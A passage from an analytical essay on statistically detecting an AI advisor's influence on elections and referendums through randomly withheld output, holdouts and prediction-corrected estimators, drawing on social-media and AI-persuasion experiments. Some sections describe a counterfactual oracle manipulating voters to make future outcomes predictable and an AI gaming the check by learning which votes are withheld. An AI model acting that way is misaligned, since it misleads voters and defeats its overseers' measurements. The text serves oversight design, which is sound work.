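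The algorithm kept changing, partly because Twitter used the differences between the two groups to improve its ranking. The researchers were therefore comparing the old timeline with one that kept changing. The operator of an AI that advises voters might also use each comparison to adjust the system. This would be sensible if the aim was to reduce the AI's influence, although old results would then be less informative about the current version. But a developer who wanted more influence could use the same comparison to find out which changes increased it.

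Huszár and colleagues measured what people saw, not what they decided, and a party can reach twice as many people without gaining a vote.

### Small data at Google

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang used long experiments at Google to study whether people learn to ignore search ads (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015). They had to separate this learning from the immediate effect of showing more or different ads, which was usually much larger and shifted with the seasons and with other changes to the search engine.

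Google's first solution was to show both groups the same ads after one group had seen the altered ads for several months. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked came from their earlier experience. However, Google couldn't measure this difference until the treatment was over.

The second solution gave results while the experiment was still running. Each day, Google showed the altered ads to a new random set of users who normally saw the standard ones. Analysts compared these users' clicks with those of users who had seen the altered ads for weeks. Both groups saw the altered ads that day, so a difference in their clicks again reflected what the long-term group had learned.

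The first method could help with the problem noted earlier, that a vote held without the AI's output may still reflect years of using it. Suppose an operator has given the output to a random half of a country's regions for ten years and never to the other half. The operator then withholds it from everyone in the next referendum, which would also be an erasure event. A difference between the two halves would be evidence of what those ten years had changed.

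In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and O'Brien report that people in Google's experiments became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had seen before. Because of these findings, Google changed how it ranked ads and cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half.

But Hohnhold and colleagues ran short of data when they tried to predict how users would respond to future changes. Each study took about three months and supplied only one observation of how a change in the ads affected users in the long run, however many people it included. They called this "extremely small data at Google". They turned to simple, interpretable models and warned that several studies of similar changes should not count as independent tests of a model.

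Sigerson and colleagues report the same shortage across the industry more than ten years later. Many companies have too few relevant long experiments to learn from them alone how early results translate into later ones. So even a company with a huge number of users has a small sample when each intervention is one data point. An electorate that wants to know how the AI affects its collective decisions has a small sample from the start.

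### From users to electorates

An electorate can randomly assign a permanent holdout group, but permanent assignment works less well when there are few units. Lasting differences between people average out almost completely among 15 million Facebook users, but not when the holdout is one region out of 50. With the earlier figures for regional variation, a comparison between that region and the others has a standard error of about 4.3 points in one vote. Averaging over ten votes would lower this to 1.4 points if the region's deviations were unrelated from one vote to the next. But if the region gradually moved left because its industries closed, analysts would mistake part of that shift for the effect of going without the AI, and more votes would not correct the error. Drawing new regions for each vote avoids this problem, although the newly chosen regions would have used the AI before.

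A permanent holdout also does little for the AI's incentive to predict honestly, which depends on an unpredictable draw that covers the whole electorate.

Companies have also learned to decide in advance what a holdout is for. *SQR* (2018), a paper on how to release new features, reports that most long-term holdouts run for a long time and end "without any learning". It recommends them only to answer a clear question, such as whether users need time to discover a feature. Spotify advises naming an owner and a review date before the holdout begins. Facebook's experience is a partial exception. The researchers who surveyed its users in 2022 had, in the words of Collis and colleagues, "stumbled upon" a group that the company had set up for another purpose. They could use it only because Facebook had kept the assignment intact for nine years.

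An electorate would need a firmer commitment to withholding than a company does, because officials may be tempted to cancel it when a vote looks close or important, which would undo the random assignment. Publishing the withholding rate and the planned analysis before the first random draw would at least make such cancellations visible.

The stakes for each unit also differ. People in Facebook's holdout miss some ads without knowing they are in an experiment, and they could start seeing ads the next day if the company ended it. Voters would probably notice if an AI they relied on stopped responding, and some would turn to another one. If a town narrowly rejected a flood barrier because its voters lacked information the AI would have given them, restoring the output the next morning would not change the result, and the town might wait years for another vote.

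## How large an influence is there to detect, and what hides it?

The smaller an AI's influence, the more votes it takes to detect. The examples so far mostly assumed an influence of 2 or 5 points. Several large experiments give a sense of what sizes are realistic. They measured how people's votes or opinions changed when they went without social media or political ads, or talked to an AI.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

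*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which researchers from universities and Meta paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to stop using the platform before the US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 27% to stay off for the six weeks before election day and the rest to stay off for one week.

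Leaving Facebook hardly changed turnout or polarization. For turnout, the 95% confidence intervals rule out effects of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. People who left did participate less in politics, mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions.

The researchers scored each participant 1 for voting for Donald Trump, −1 for Joe Biden and 0 for anything else. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026 (confidence interval 0.005 to 0.046), as if 13 of every 1,000 participants had switched from Trump to Biden. As a share of the two-party vote, the estimate is 1.16 points. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect on votes.

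Although the Facebook interval excludes zero, the researchers do not count the result as significant. Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, so they had committed in advance to requiring an adjusted p-value below 0.05, and the adjusted value was 0.076.

The interval implies a standard error of about 0.0105 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.029, or roughly 1.3 points of the two-party vote, even without the adjustment. So nearly 20,000 people were slightly too few to reliably detect an effect as large as the estimate. The participants were also unusual, since only 52,821 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited agreed to take part and were willing to leave the platform. Their friends mostly stayed on Facebook, so the estimate omits most of any collective effect.

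### Six weeks without political ads

In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied the same election with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For six weeks, Meta replaced all political ads in the feeds of a random group with other ads. This is closer to withholding an AI's output, because participants kept everything else on the platform and did not know the experiment concerned ads.

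Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing political ads had no detectable effect on any of the nine main outcomes, which included turnout, polarization and votes. One likely reason is that few of the ads were meant to change anyone's mind. Of the presidential ads the control group saw on Facebook, 46% were for fundraising and 26% were for persuasion, and most reached people who already supported the party being promoted.

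The researchers describe the ads' overall impact as "minimal at best". But their intervals exclude only effects on the vote larger than 0.027 on the same scale from −1 to 1, or about 1.4 points of vote share, so the ads could still have an effect large enough to decide a close election.

For some Facebook users in the experiment, Meta removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data about people. Trump's score rose by 0.027 in this group, a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in 100. However, removing all political ads, including these, had no such effect, and the researchers think the result was probably a false alarm. They compared nine outcomes for each of three treatments, and in 27 comparisons, chance alone should produce one or two results that pass the usual 5% threshold.

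A strict correction for 27 comparisons would raise the multiplier in the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 to about 4, which doubles the sample needed. An operator who withholds an AI's output can avoid this increase by naming one main outcome, such as the yes share, before the first draw.

### Conversations with AI

AI conversations have larger effects than political advertising, at least right after people have them. In the US part of the trials by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, more than 2,300 people discussed the 2024 presidential election with an AI that argued for one of the candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average shift at 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on votes. The AI had more effect on people who opposed its candidate. The version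 that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

People's views on policies move further than their views on well-known candidates. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o had about 70% of the effect of a conversation with the model.

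A later series of trials compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The advantage seems to come from the volume of text AI can produce. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

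These effects fade, but slowly enough to matter in a campaign:

| Subject of the conversation | Effect right after it (points) | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential candidates, 2024 | 2–3 | About a third left after one month |
| British political issues, GPT-4o only | Roughly 10 | 36–42% left after one month |
| British political issues, several newer models | 12.9 | 1.9 points left after 5–10 months |

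The last row covers 2,782 people whom the researchers recontacted in September 2026. The confidence interval for the remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

All of these trials measured opinions, which predict behaviour poorly. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support the cause, while most of the signatures it won came from people who already supported it.

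An AI might therefore change an election by bringing supporters to the polls. Opinion surveys would miss this effect, but an erasure event could capture it because officials count votes.

### From volunteers to an electorate

A 10-point shift among people who talk to an AI moves the electorate by less than 10 points, because most voters have no such conversation. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the November 2026 elections (see also *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older ones. Of the people who used chatbots this way, 40%, or about 3% of all adults, asked for suggestions about how to choose a candidate.

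Other measures of use are higher. In a May poll described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of registered voters planned to ask chatbots for political information. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of adults get news from chatbots. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that about half of adults have ever used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024.

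Multiplying the share of voters who use an AI by its effect on each of them gives a rough estimate of its effect on the whole electorate. The table below does this for four cases, then applies the earlier formula with results that vary by 6 points and a 10% withholding rate. The last column uses the regional comparison, where the operator withholds the output from 5 of 50 regions and can detect an effect of 5.6 points in one election. It assumes that the AI's influence is the same in every election and does not cross regional borders.

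| Case | Voters using the AI | Effect on each user (points) | Effect on the result (points) | Whole votes needed | Elections needed with 5 of 50 regions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates, a month after the conversation | 8% | 1 | 0.08 | 490,000 | 4,900 |
| Candidates, right after the conversation | 8% | 3 | 0.24 | 54,000 | 544 |
| A policy question, right after the conversation | 8% | 10 | 0.8 | 4,900 | 49 |
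| A policy question, much wider use | 50% | 10 | 5 | 125 | 2 |

The third column treats a point of support as a point of vote share, which is only a guess. The effects could easily be smaller than in the table, because the researchers paid people to take part and, in most of these trials, told the AI to argue for one side. A chatbot that simply answers questions might push some voters one way and some the other. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also doubt that people will choose to have long, demanding political discussions outside a survey.

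The effects could also be larger. Users talk to other voters, and the Facebook ads in Mexico affected people in untargeted areas almost as much as people in targeted ones. A published forecast could reach nearly everyone through the news, but none of these trials tested one, so the 5-point shift in the tram example remains an assumption.

An influence too small to detect can still change decisions. Suppose an AI adds 0.8 points to the yes share in every referendum, and that without it the yes share would average 50% with a standard deviation of 6 points. The AI changes the outcome when the yes share would otherwise have fallen less than 0.8 points short of half, which happens in about one referendum in 19. With three referendums a year, that is about one changed result every six years. If the AI's output were withheld from a random 10% of referendums, analysts comparing those results with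 the rest would need more than 1,600 years to detect the influence reliably. By then, the AI would have changed more than 200 results.

### Leakage

These calculations assume that people go without AI when the operator withholds the output, but some will turn to another chatbot. Leakage is AI influence that reaches the withheld group anyway, and it makes that group resemble everyone else.

Suppose the AI moves the result by δ₁, and a share c of the people it would have reached use another system instead. If everyone's use of that other system would move the result by δ₂, the measured difference is

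δ₁ − c × δ₂

When the two systems have the same influence, δ, the difference shrinks to (1 − c) × δ. The sample needed is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so it is 1/(1 − c)² times as large. The figures below are for a true influence of 5 points, a 10% withholding rate and three referendums a year.

| Share who switch to another AI (c) | Measured difference (points) | Sample needed, compared with no leakage | Years needed |
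|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 42 |
| 17% | 4.2 | 1.4 times | 60 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4 times | 167 |
| 80% | 1 | 25 times | 1,045 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 100 times | 4,181 |

The 17% comes from the deactivation experiment. Before it began, about 90% of participants used their platform on a typical day. Among those assigned to stay off for six weeks, about 15% still did, even though logging in meant losing a payment. That is a sixth of the usual level, or about 17%.

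People also replaced the platform with similar ones. Allcott and colleagues tracked some participants' phones and found that those who left Facebook spent about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social media and news apps, which made up for 26% of the time the control group spent on Facebook. Among those who left Instagram, the figure was 57%. If voters replaced 57% of an AI's influence, the sample would have to be more than five times as large. The actual replacement rate could be higher, because one chatbot can answer many of the same questions as another.

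Analysts can correct the size of the estimate but not the loss of power. Allcott and colleagues measured how much each person's use had fallen and, in effect, divided the difference between the groups by the average fall. If half of an AI's users switch to an equally influential system, dividing the measured difference of 2.5 points by 0.5 gives the true effect of 5 points. But the division also doubles the standard error, so the effect is no easier to distinguish from chance.

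The correction also requires knowing c, which is harder to measure for AI than for Facebook. Meta could see who logged in, but no AI company can see who uses a rival's chatbot, and people may not notice that they are reading AI output. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* predicts that far more voters will see AI-written election information in search results than will ask a chatbot for it.

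If users switch to another AI when the first one's output is withheld, and the second pushes in the opposite direction, the measured difference overstates the first AI's influence. Suppose the first AI adds 5 points to the yes share, and half of the users who lose access to it switch to one that subtracts 5. Withholding then lowers the yes share in that group to 2.5 points below what it would be with no AI, so the measured difference is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 points.

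Whether switching counts as an error depends on what the operator wants to know. If a developer wants to know how much its own product changes the result, given that voters would otherwise use a rival's, 7.5 points is the right answer. An electorate that wants to know what it would decide without AI has to simultaneously keep every AI system from influencing the vote.

### Withholding several systems at once

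If k developers each withhold their output with probability ε, using separate draws, all of them are absent together with probability

ε^k

If each developer independently withholds its system's output from 10% of votes, the chance that a vote is free of all the systems is 1 in 100 with two systems and 1 in 1,000 with three. With three referendums a year, the average wait for such a vote would be 33 years with two systems and 333 years with three. For one vote in ten to be free of all three systems, each developer would have to withhold its output 46% of the time.

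Separate draws can also make every system seem to have almost no influence. Suppose two AIs publish the same forecast for the tram line, 53%, and either forecast alone would raise the yes vote from 48% to 53%. When the first developer withholds its forecast, the second is still public nine times out of ten, so the yes vote averages 52.5%. Each developer will therefore estimate its influence at 0.5 points, although the two forecasts together raise the vote by 5 points.

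The same overlap is why Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out asking a second oracle after an erasure. With E₁ and E₂ standing for the erasure of each oracle's answer, the town wants the first oracle to predict

E(F | E₁, E₂)

which is the expected result when nobody has read either answer. If people are going to consult the second oracle, the first will predict E(F | E₁) instead. When the second oracle's answer raises the yes vote to 53%, the first predicts 53% and not the 48% that the town wanted to know.

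This can happen without anyone breaking the rules if two developers adopt the design separately, each with its own coin. Each oracle then learns from votes in which its own answer was hidden but the other's was usually public. In the tram example, both would learn to predict 52.5%, and each would seem accurate because of the other's influence.

The developers would therefore have to share one random draw and use it in the same way. The chance that all their systems are withheld at once would then be ε again, however many there are. The developers would also have to agree on which decisions count and when withholding begins. If one system were withheld starting a month before the vote and another starting only a week before, people could use the second in place of the first for three weeks.

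A developer that refused to join would reintroduce leakage. If its system picked up 30% of the other systems' influence whenever their output was withheld, the sample would have to be twice as large. No agreement among companies would cover models that people run on their own computers, and these can be persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took a small downloadable model and trained another model to pick the most persuasive of its possible replies. This raised the small model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much bigger commercial model.

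### Influence from earlier decisions

Even if every system goes silent for one vote, people still hold opinions they formed with AI's help before earlier votes. Suppose the AI adds δ points each time people use it, and a share r of its accumulated influence survives until the next vote on a related question. After a long run of votes with the output, its total influence is

δ + rδ + r²δ + … = δ/(1 − r)

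If the operator then withholds the output once, the fresh influence disappears but the carried-over influence, rδ/(1 − r), remains. The difference is always δ, so comparing votes with and without the output misses the carried-over influence.

The persuasion trials suggest values for r. If about 40% of the effect survives, as it did after one month, an AI that adds 5 points each time has a total influence of 8.3 points. If a town would have voted 48% yes without ever using the AI, it votes 51.3% yes when the operator withholds the output, and the tram line passes. If only 15% survives, as after 5 to 10 months, the vote without the output is 48.9% and the tram line fails. These figures hold only if the effects of repeated conversations add up and the old opinions affect how people vote on the new question. Views about a party might carry over from one election to the next, but views about a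 broadcasting fee would probably have little effect on a vote about trams.

A counterfactual oracle would correctly predict 51.3%. To bring the result closer to 48%, the operator would have to stop the AI's output on the subject many months before the vote.

Withholding an AI's output can also affect later votes, when the output is available again. People who had been paid to leave Facebook for six weeks still used it less than the control group in late December 2020, almost two months after the payments ended. Over the whole period after the experiment, they spent 23% less time on it. For Instagram, the reduction was 15%. If voters used an AI 23% less in the first vote when its output returned, an influence of 5 points would fall to about 3.9. Analysts who treated that vote like any other with the output available would underestimate the AI's usual influence.

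Carry-over could also give the AI a reason to manipulate people. If a counterfactual oracle also cares about rewards for later questions, it could use today's answer to make future votes easier to predict, for instance by strengthening voters' loyalty to one party. It would then earn more reward whenever a later answer was erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke require that another of their designs, an oracle that must choose from a short list of safe answers, care only about the reward for its next answer. A counterfactual oracle that advises the same electorate for years needs the same restriction.

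Past influence can also determine which questions reach the ballot. If an AI's forecast led the town to build the tram line, the town may later vote on its fares. Withholding the AI's forecast for the second vote shows what people think of the fares without its advice, but without the first forecast there might have been no tram line and so no vote on fares.

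## How can each withheld decision be made to tell more?

A country with three referendums a year can't easily hold more, so an operator who wants better estimates has to learn more from each one. The operator can put the same question to several separate groups that have not seen the AI's output. Analysts can also use what was known about a vote beforehand to reduce the effect of chance on their estimates.

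### Several groups for one question

Suppose the operator gathers several panels of randomly chosen residents, withholds AI output from all of them and asks each panel whether to build the tram line. If the share of members answering yes has a standard deviation of τ across panels, the average share over G panels has a standard error of τ/√G. The number of panels the operator needs therefore depends on how much such groups differ, which several experiments have measured.

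Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, found that deliberation made erratic dollar awards even more erratic in mock juries. An earlier version of the paper, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 3,048 citizens in Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 509 juries, nearly all with six members. Each jury watched a video about one of 15 personal injury cases, then tried to agree unanimously on how severely to punish the defendant, once on a scale from 0 to 8 and once in dollars. In the case of a child who had swallowed a lot of allergy medicine, the middle 80% of juries awarded between $1 million and $50 million.

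The juries agreed much more when they answered on the scale than when they answered in dollars. The researchers repeatedly drew one jury for each case and compared the resulting sets of 15 verdicts. The typical correlation between two sets was 0.69 for ratings and 0.24 for dollars. The paper squares the dollar correlation and concludes that 94% of the variance in awards is noise. But when two juries have only the case in common, the correlation itself is the share of variance that comes from the case, so noise accounts for about 76% of the variance in awards and 31% of the variance in ratings. By this measure, about seven juries answering in dollars would together be as consistent as one jury answering on the scale. An operator who asks for an answer within fixed limits can therefore use far fewer panels.

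The ratings had an overall standard deviation of 2.37 points, so a noise share of 31% means that juries judging the same case typically differed from its average by 1.3 points. Subtracting the variance of the 15 case averages from the total variance gives 1.6 points instead, so 1.5 is a reasonable compromise.

Interviewing people individually would be cheaper than running panels, but it would not show what groups decide. Deliberation lowered the ratings in the mildest cases and raised them in the others. In the five cases with the highest awards, juries awarded about five times as much as individuals did.

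#### Groups that drift apart

Groups can also diverge because people copy those who answered before them. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this on a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest belonged to one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world.

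Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. For comparison, they randomly split the people who had chosen independently into two halves, 1,000 times. Download shares differed more between worlds than between halves, and the difference grew when the website listed songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

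Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the same design to politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. In their first experiment, 2,271 Democrats and Republicans responded to 20 statements on unfamiliar issues. In eight of the ten worlds, participants could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in at least one world and less supportive in another. The responses of the first ten people strongly predicted those of later participants.

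The gap between the two parties' support for a statement differed by an average of 28 percentage points from one of these worlds to another. If everyone had answered independently, the average difference would have been at most about 8 points. A difference of 28 points implies a standard deviation of about 25, which is what groups of 16 independent people would produce. Each world had about 226 members, so most of them added almost nothing to the estimate of the typical gap. Adding more worlds would have improved that estimate far more than enlarging the existing ones.

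This is probably close to a worst case, because Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few settled opinions. In their second experiment, where participants had to explain and predict the parties' positions before giving their own views, social influence was weaker and the results were more predictable. Decisions should vary less in a town that has argued about a tram line for years than among people hearing about a question for the first time. There is also some dispute about whether such differences last. In the music experiment, they stayed fairly stable as more people joined, but a later reanalysis cited by Macy and colleagues found that the worlds were converging toward the choices people made independently.

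Small groups may reach much the same decision each time they deliberate on similar cases. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, brought the same online juries together again for similar cases, changing the members' pseudonyms so that they did not realize they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research suggested that chance remarks at the start would lead the discussions in different directions. If this holds more widely, groups differ mainly because they have different members, and an operator who reconvenes one panel several times will learn little about the rest of the town.

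#### Two citizens' juries

*Commercial use of health data* (Tully, Hassan and colleagues, 2019) reports on two four-day citizens' juries, one in Manchester and the other in York a week later. Both juries had the same questions, witnesses and facilitators. Each had 18 members, and the organizers matched the juries by age, gender, ethnicity, education and earlier views on privacy. The jurors voted on whether eight uses of anonymized patient data were acceptable.

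| Use of patient data | Manchester, votes in favor out of 18 | York, votes in favor out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping paramedics recognize strokes | 17 | 18 |
| Identifying frail patients who need more care | 9 | 13 |
| Improving care for alcohol-related problems | 13 | 16 |
| Planning for emergency demand | 10 | 13 |
| A drug company's study of diabetes prescriptions | 13 | 14 |
| Training software to diagnose sepsis | 15 | 15 |
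| Designing a fitness app | 1 | 1 |
| Assessing heart attack risk for a health club chain | 0 | 0 |

These differences are about as large as chance would produce if all 36 people had voted independently. The squared differences add up to 36, and the expected total is about 37. Deliberation therefore added no visible variation, although some could easily go unnoticed with only one pair of juries. On frail patients, support in Manchester fell from 16 votes before the deliberations to 9 afterward, while in York it fell only from 14 to 13. The larger drop in Manchester could be due to how the discussion there happened to develop, or to chance.

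#### Two, five or twenty groups

The table below shows the standard error of the average for different numbers of groups. The second column uses the 1.5 points from the mock juries. The third assumes juries of 18 people who vote independently on an evenly divided question, and the fourth uses the 25 points from the political experiment.

| Number of groups | Mock juries (points on a 0–8 scale) | Citizens' juries of 18 (percentage points of the yes share) | Political worlds (percentage points of the gap between parties) |
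|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 12 | 25 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 5 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 3 | 6 |

An operator with no earlier estimate of τ has to calculate it from the groups themselves, and two groups are too few. Tully and colleagues used two juries, and so did *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. A 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the average with two groups, 2.8 with five, and 2.1 with twenty.

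Even a perfectly known average would not show for certain how the town would have voted, because the result of its single vote would also have varied by chance. If panels average 48% yes and a single vote typically differs from that by 3 points, the tram line would still have passed about one time in four.

Extra groups also do little for averages across many decisions. Suppose yes shares have a standard deviation of 6 points, with differences between questions alone producing a standard deviation of 5.2 and chance in each vote producing one of 3. With four erasure events, the estimate of the average uninfluenced outcome then has a standard error of 3 points. Putting each of the four questions to 20 groups lowers it only to 2.6, because the number of questions hasn't changed.

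Replication is more useful for measuring the AI's influence on one question. The operator could show the tram forecast to ten of 20 panels, chosen at random, and withhold it from the other ten. All the panels face the same question, so differences between questions don't affect the comparison. If each panel has 100 members who vote independently, the standard error is 2.2 points and the minimum detectable effect is about 6.6 points, slightly larger than in the earlier comparison of 50 regions. The town itself could still have the forecast. But, price aside, 20 panels on one question is about a third of all the assemblies the OECD counted across 28 countries in its busiest year.

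#### What a panel cannot copy

Panel members know that their vote will not build a tram line or raise anyone's taxes. They also miss most of what surrounds a real vote, such as party campaigns, advertising and arguments in the local news. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets than on their website, because marketing and the media reinforce it. If the same is true of politics, real votes could vary more than panel votes.

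Juries and referendums also differ in turnout. Each member of the British health juries received £400 plus expenses, and all of them attended all four days. In a referendum, many people stay home, and an AI's forecast may change who stays home.

Adding panels does not remove an error they all share. One York juror complained that the commercial uses of data came last, when most people were tired and questioned them less. Twenty juries with the same program would have had the same problem. If panels are typically 4 points more favorable to tram lines than voters are, 20 of them will give a precise but wrong estimate of about 52% support in a town that would have voted 48%.

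The operator can measure this error only by running panels alongside erasure events, which are real votes where everyone goes without the output. Each event gives one comparison between panels and voters. If the gap between them has a standard deviation of 3 points across questions, averaging it over four events gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Panels therefore make erasure events more informative but cannot replace them.

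A council could restore some of the stakes by promising to adopt the decision of one panel, chosen at random after all the panels have voted. With 20 panels, each would have a 5% chance of deciding the matter. This would make members take the vote more seriously, but it would not recreate a campaign.

### Correcting predictions with their own errors

A counterfactual oracle already predicts the uninfluenced outcome of every vote, including votes in which people see its output. Analysts can average all of these predictions and use the erasure events to correct the average. If f is the prediction for a vote and Y its uninfluenced result, the estimate for N votes, K of them withheld, is

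(average of f over all N votes) + (average of Y − f over the K withheld votes)

Suppose the AI's predictions for ten referendums average 51% yes, and the operator withholds its output in two of them. The AI predicted 46% and 38% for these two, and the results were 44% and 34%. The simple average of the withheld results is 39%, which is low because the two randomly chosen proposals happened to be unpopular. The predictions were 2 and 4 points too high, or 3 on average, so the corrected estimate is 51 − 3 = 48%.

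The estimate has no systematic error even if the AI is inaccurate or dishonest, provided that the withheld votes are a random sample of all N. An AI that added 5 points to every prediction would also add 5 points to every error, and the two would cancel. What matters is how much the errors vary. If S is their standard deviation and K is fixed in advance, the variance of the estimate is

S² × (1/K − 1/N)

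The 1/N appears because the target is the average over these particular votes, so if the operator withheld all of them, nothing would be left to estimate. Without predictions, the formula uses σ, the spread of the results themselves, instead of S.

With 100 votes, ten of them withheld and σ at 6 points, the unadjusted standard error is 1.8 points. Adjusting for the AI's predictions lowers it to 0.9 if the prediction errors have a spread of 3 points. Without the predictions, the operator would have to withhold 31 votes to get the same standard error. When the withheld votes are a very small share of the total, halving the spread improves precision as much as withholding four times as many votes. For example, ten withheld votes among 10,000 would then give the same precision as about 40 without the predictions.

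The same predictions also make the estimate of the average influence effect more precise. Analysts compare the average of Y − f in released votes with the average in withheld votes, where Y is now whatever result occurred. An unpopular proposal has a low prediction as well as a low result, so it no longer distorts the comparison. With 100 votes, a 10% withholding rate and a spread of 3 points in Y − f, the minimum detectable effect falls from 5.6 points to 2.8.

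#### Related methods

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Prediction-powered inference, a method from machine learning, makes the same correction in its basic form. It combines a few cases where researchers know the true answer with many where they have only a model's prediction. Here the known answers are the results of erasure events.

Internet companies use a closely related method called CUPED, which Microsoft researchers developed for A/B tests, the randomized comparisons of two versions of a product. It subtracts a multiple of each user's earlier behavior from that user's result in the test. With the best multiple, the variance falls to 1 − r² of its original value, where r is the correlation between earlier behavior and the result. For referendums, the earlier information could be an opinion poll, the town's past votes on similar questions or the AI's prediction.

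The table below applies this to the example of three referendums a year with a 10% withholding rate and results that vary by 6 points.

| Correlation between earlier information and result | Remaining spread (points) | Equivalent increase in erasures | Years to detect a 2-point influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | none | 260 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 1.3 times | 200 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 2 times | 130 |
| 0.87 | 3.0 | 4 times | 65 |
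| 0.95 | 1.9 | 10 times | 25 |

A mediocre predictor hardly helps, and even with an excellent one, analysts would still wait decades. They also have to choose the multiple, and three erasures are far too few to estimate it from. They could estimate it from referendums held before the AI existed or fix it at 1, as the prediction-corrected estimate does. At a multiple of 1, a predictor whose errors vary more than the results do would make the estimate worse.

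The operator also has to learn the spread of the errors from erasures, and three erasures give only a very rough figure. The adjusted estimate might be very accurate, but the operator could not yet show that it was.

#### When the correction works

The AI has to commit to its prediction before the random draw. Suppose it learns which votes the operator will withhold, predicts those accurately and adds 5 points to its predictions for the rest. The withheld votes show no error, so analysts make no correction. If the operator withholds 10% of votes, the estimated average is 4.5 points too high.

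The operator also has to know each vote's probability of being withheld. If officials quietly cancelled the withholding in close votes, an AI that misses by 1 point on easy votes and 6 on close ones would appear far more accurate than it is.

Finally, the AI's output must not have affected the information that analysts adjust for. Suppose the AI's forecast raises support for the tram line from 48% to 53%. A poll taken a week later finds 53%, and the town then votes 53% yes. In a similar town without the forecast, the poll and the vote both come to 48%. Subtracting the poll from the result gives zero in both towns, which wrongly suggests that the AI had no influence. A poll taken just before the release avoids this error. It may still reflect what people learned from the AI in earlier years, but random assignment makes that equally likely in withheld and released votes.

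### Borrowing from other votes and earlier measurements

Adjustment by information fixed in advance reduces chance error without adding a systematic one. Other methods reduce chance error further by accepting some bias.

One is hierarchical pooling, the multilevel modeling that Gelman recommends for the winner's curse. Analysts estimate the AI's influence on each kind of decision but pull each estimate toward the overall average, and they pull hardest on those with the least data. Suppose the AI adds 2 points to the yes share on average, and its true effect varies by 2 points between subjects. A few erasures on transport questions give an estimate of 8 points with a standard error of 6. The model gives that estimate a weight of only

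2² / (2² + 6²) = 0.1

and reports 2 + 0.1 × (8 − 2) = 2.6 points, with a standard error of 1.9.

This is a sensible guess if transport is an ordinary subject, which depends on whether the decisions are comparable. But if the AI adds 12 points to votes on transport, the model's estimate will average about 3. Pooling lowers the typical error over all subjects by making exceptional ones look ordinary, and a safeguard against manipulation is meant partly to find those exceptions. Pooling also requires an estimate of how much the effect varies between subjects, and a handful of erasures is too few to provide one.

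Analysts can also replace the final result with a proxy, an outcome they can measure sooner or more often. They might poll voters the day after a forecast appears, or withhold the AI's output for random weeks of a campaign and compare polls between weeks. One referendum could then supply a dozen observations. But voters would remember what they had read in other weeks, so these comparisons would miss part of the AI's influence.

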